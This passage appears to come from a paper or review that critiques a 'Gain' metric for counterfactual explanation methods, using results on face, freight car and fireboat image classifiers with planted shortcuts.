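Gain also has limits. Only false counterfactuals enter the training set, so a method gets no credit for faithfully showing the correct features. A classifier without a shortcut has nothing to repair, and a method with a high Gain on one task may not help with another.

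Bender and colleagues argue that adversarial changes can't inflate Gain as they can the other scores, because the student learns nothing from an edit without meaning. DiME's 2025 results on tagged faces fit this argument, since it produced many flips but few were confirmed, and Gain was almost zero. But an invisible change still enters the training set, because the teacher finds blond hair in both pictures and marks the counterfactual as false. Training on adversarial examples can change which features a network relies on, so these edits may affect accuracy. Repeating the repair with only the unconfirmed flips would show how large that effect is.

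Gains on natural photographs can also depend on very few images. DiDAE's repair of the freight car classifier raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, a Gain of 21.6%. Before the repair, the classifier misclassified 1 of 28 freight cars with tracks and 1 of 17 passenger cars with tracks. Correcting the one freight car error alone would raise the average over the four groups by 0.9 points, slightly more than the whole improvement. The repair of the fireboat classifier is better evidence because accuracy improved mostly on images without a water jet, as expected from the planted shortcut. It rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on those images, compared with 98.8% to 99.3% on images with a jet.

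A better test of the few-images objection would vary the number of counterfactuals, for example 10, 50, 200 and 800, and plot each method's Gain. If DiME reached its 69% with 50 images, Square would be too easy to separate good methods from mediocre ones. If DiME needed all 800 while SCE needed 50, the curves would show a difference in quality that can't be seen in the final Gain.
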